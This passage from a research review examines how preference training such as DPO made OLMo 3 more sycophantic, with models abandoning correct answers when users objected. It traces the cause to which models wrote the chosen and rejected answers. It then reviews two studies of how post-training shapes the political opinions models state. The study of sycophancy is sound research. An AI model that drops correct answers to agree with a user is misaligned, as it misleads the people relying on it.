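| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled OLMo 3's main sycophancy rate, and RLVR did not undo the increase. In Tülu 3, DPO lowered the rate. The columns for named options show that OLMo 3 gave in almost every time a user proposed a specific wrong answer, even after SFT alone. DPO made an already sycophantic model give in to vaguer objections as well.

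The test is also harsh because the model has to reply with a single letter, so it can't defend its first answer or ask for the user's evidence. A model that gives in under these conditions might stick to its first answer in an ordinary conversation.

### How neutral-looking pairs can make a model sycophantic

OLMo 3's preference data contains almost no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs, and in those pairs both answers do what the user asks. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer agreed with the user's position. Agreement was slightly less common in the chosen answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, this data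 should make a model less sycophantic.

The researchers traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In the delta-learning half of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. On the same test, the 32B model changed 13.6% of its correct answers and the 0.6B model 0.6%. DPO on these pairs rewards the larger model's habits along with its better answers. A model trained to write more like the 32B model might also respond to objections more like it, even if no training example contains an objection.

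Retraining OLMo 3 7B's SFT checkpoint on different data supports this account.

| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on all the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs, with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the full dataset (the released model) | 31.6% |

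Imitating the chosen answers produced slightly less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers accounts for much of the effect. Six other preference methods, including SimPO and KTO, also showed the effect, with rates between 32% and 45%.

The GPT-judged pairs raised the sycophancy rate less than the delta-learning pairs did, probably because the answers in the GPT-judged pairs came from a pool of 23 models, so a highly sycophantic model sometimes wrote the rejected answer. The rate still rose, perhaps because larger models tend to be both better and more sycophantic.

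Reversing the delta-learning labels nearly eliminated the behavior, but the resulting model scored 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint. The score fell partly because the model often reached the limit on answer length before choosing an option.

The researchers then tried other pairs of models as sources of the chosen and rejected answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This suggests that a trained model's sycophancy depends on that ratio rather than on how sycophantic the source of the chosen answers is by itself.

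| Source of chosen / rejected answers | Sycophancy rates of the two sources | Rate of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3% / 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |

In the first row, the trained model became far more sycophantic than either source. DPO also overshot its data in the experiment with bold headings.

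The last row doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so preferring its answers should have lowered the sycophancy rate or left it unchanged, but the rate doubled. The gap in size or ability between the two sources may also matter. In most runs, the larger model was also the more sycophantic one, so the two explanations are hard to separate. With the OLMo 2 models, however, the smaller one is more sycophantic, and the results followed sycophancy rather than size, though the changes were small.

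The same researchers kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these new pairs raised the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas DPO on Tülu 3's own judged pairs had lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that the data caused the difference between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. But when users named a wrong option, the retrained model gave in 59.7% of the time, less often than the SFT checkpoint (71.4%). Responses to the two kinds of objection evidently don't reflect a single tendency.

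The researchers used the model's internal activity to find the pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect on the sycophancy rate. The rate also grew steadily with the number of randomly chosen delta-learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 31.1% with 75,000. This suggests that pairs throughout the dataset each contribute a little to the effect. A developer would probably do better to change which models write the answers, or to test for sycophancy after DPO, than to search for bad examples. The experiments cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and factual multiple-choice questions, so the effect could differ in larger models or in personal conversations.

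### Which stage sets a model's stated opinions?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on 11 subjects, including abortion, immigration and climate policy. The researchers asked 550 questions and sampled five answers to each at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the subject, and two of the researchers agreed with its classifications in 92% of a sample. The test measures stated positions, which may not reflect anything as stable as a person's values.

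The experiments started from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SFT quickly changed the positions expressed in the models' answers, in a direction that depended on the data. After SFT on WildChat, the probability that Llama 3 3B gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

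Both shifts match the examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and most of those sampled were refusals to take a position. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's human preference data, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. They conclude that this caused "minimal to no value drift". That fairly describes many of their results, but some shifts were not small. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, a larger shift than training on Alpaca had caused in answers about immigration. With every method, neutral answers also became less common on all three topics in the paper's main table.

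The usual preference data does little to change the positions a model takes, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs take similar positions and differ mainly in style. To test this explanation, the team had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much this training changed the probability of the preferred position in the WildChat version of Llama 3 3B.

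| Subject | Preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO could therefore overturn the neutral positions that SFT had taught. The shifts on UltraFeedback were small because of the data, not because of a limit in DPO.

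The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for diverging from the reference model, and SimPO's to its fixed target margin. But they also gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as for the other two, which could explain much of its larger effect. PPO's effect wasn't always small, either. On another of their SFT models, PPO training on the opposing answers raised the probability of opposing climate action by 0.42 and of opposing progressive economic policies by 0.54.

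### What happens when the training data favors one group?

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the opinions into the training data at every stage. They took questions from American opinion surveys on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They made 11 versions of the training data, raising the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

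The team trained three pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that, like SGRPO, reinforces sampled answers with above-average scores. The team measured the models' opinions with an agreement score, the share of matching answers that sided with the first group. A score of 0.5 means the model agreed with both groups equally often.

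On questions that the training data covered, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For example, if 70% of the data favored one group, a model that exaggerated this would side with that group more than 70% of the time. SFT alone and the sequences ending in DPO exaggerated the imbalance most, and those ending in GRPO exaggerated it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

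A second experiment tested whether more training could remove an opinion the model had learned. Liu and colleagues used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that never sided with the Democratic majority to one that almost always did. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to agreeing equally with both sides, while DPO on balanced data changed each version only slightly. DPO made a strongly partisan model neutral only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other side.

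The loss functions explain this difference well. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a fraction $p$ of the training examples favor A. At its optimum, SFT makes the odds of A equal to $p/(1-p)$, whatever the model believed before. If every DPO pair contrasts A with B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a different optimum:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

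DPO multiplies the model's original odds. With balanced data, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same. The table shows the ideal results for a model that starts by giving answer A 90% of the time, with $\beta$ set to 0.5.

| Training data | Probability of A after SFT | Probability of A after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half for A, half for B | 50% | 90% |
| One-quarter for A, three-quarters for B | 25% | 50% |

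The same formula shows why DPO can exaggerate an imbalance. If a model starts out neutral and 70% of the pairs favor A, the ideal DPO model answers A 84% of the time. The formula doesn't explain why SFT also exaggerated the imbalance. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the full probabilities, so it is not only a result of counting each model's most likely answer, which would make any majority look larger.

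The opinions from the first stage could also affect a model after later training had changed its answers. In one test, the team scaled back the weight changes from the final stage. In two-stage models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers, this flipped 59% of the Democratic answers back to Republican, compared with only 1% in models that had been Democratic after both stages.

Opinions also spread through unrelated data, much as sycophancy did. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from a general test, such as GSM8K, then trained smaller models on the answers with SFT. The smaller models shifted toward their teachers' opinions, even though none of the questions asked for an opinion. This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require a preference loss.

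The two papers agree that SFT sets a model's stated opinions and that DPO tends to preserve them unless its pairs consistently favor a different position. Their headline results seem further apart because Bhatia and colleagues mostly describe ordinary preference data, which rarely contrasts opinions, while all of Liu and colleagues' data does. Their reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because the studies used different algorithms, rewards and kinds of question. PPO barely moved Llama 3 3B's opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' study, and in Liu and colleagues' study, GRPO could not make some partisan models neutral with any mixture of data. These results don't show that reinforcement learning in general preserves opinions better than DPO.
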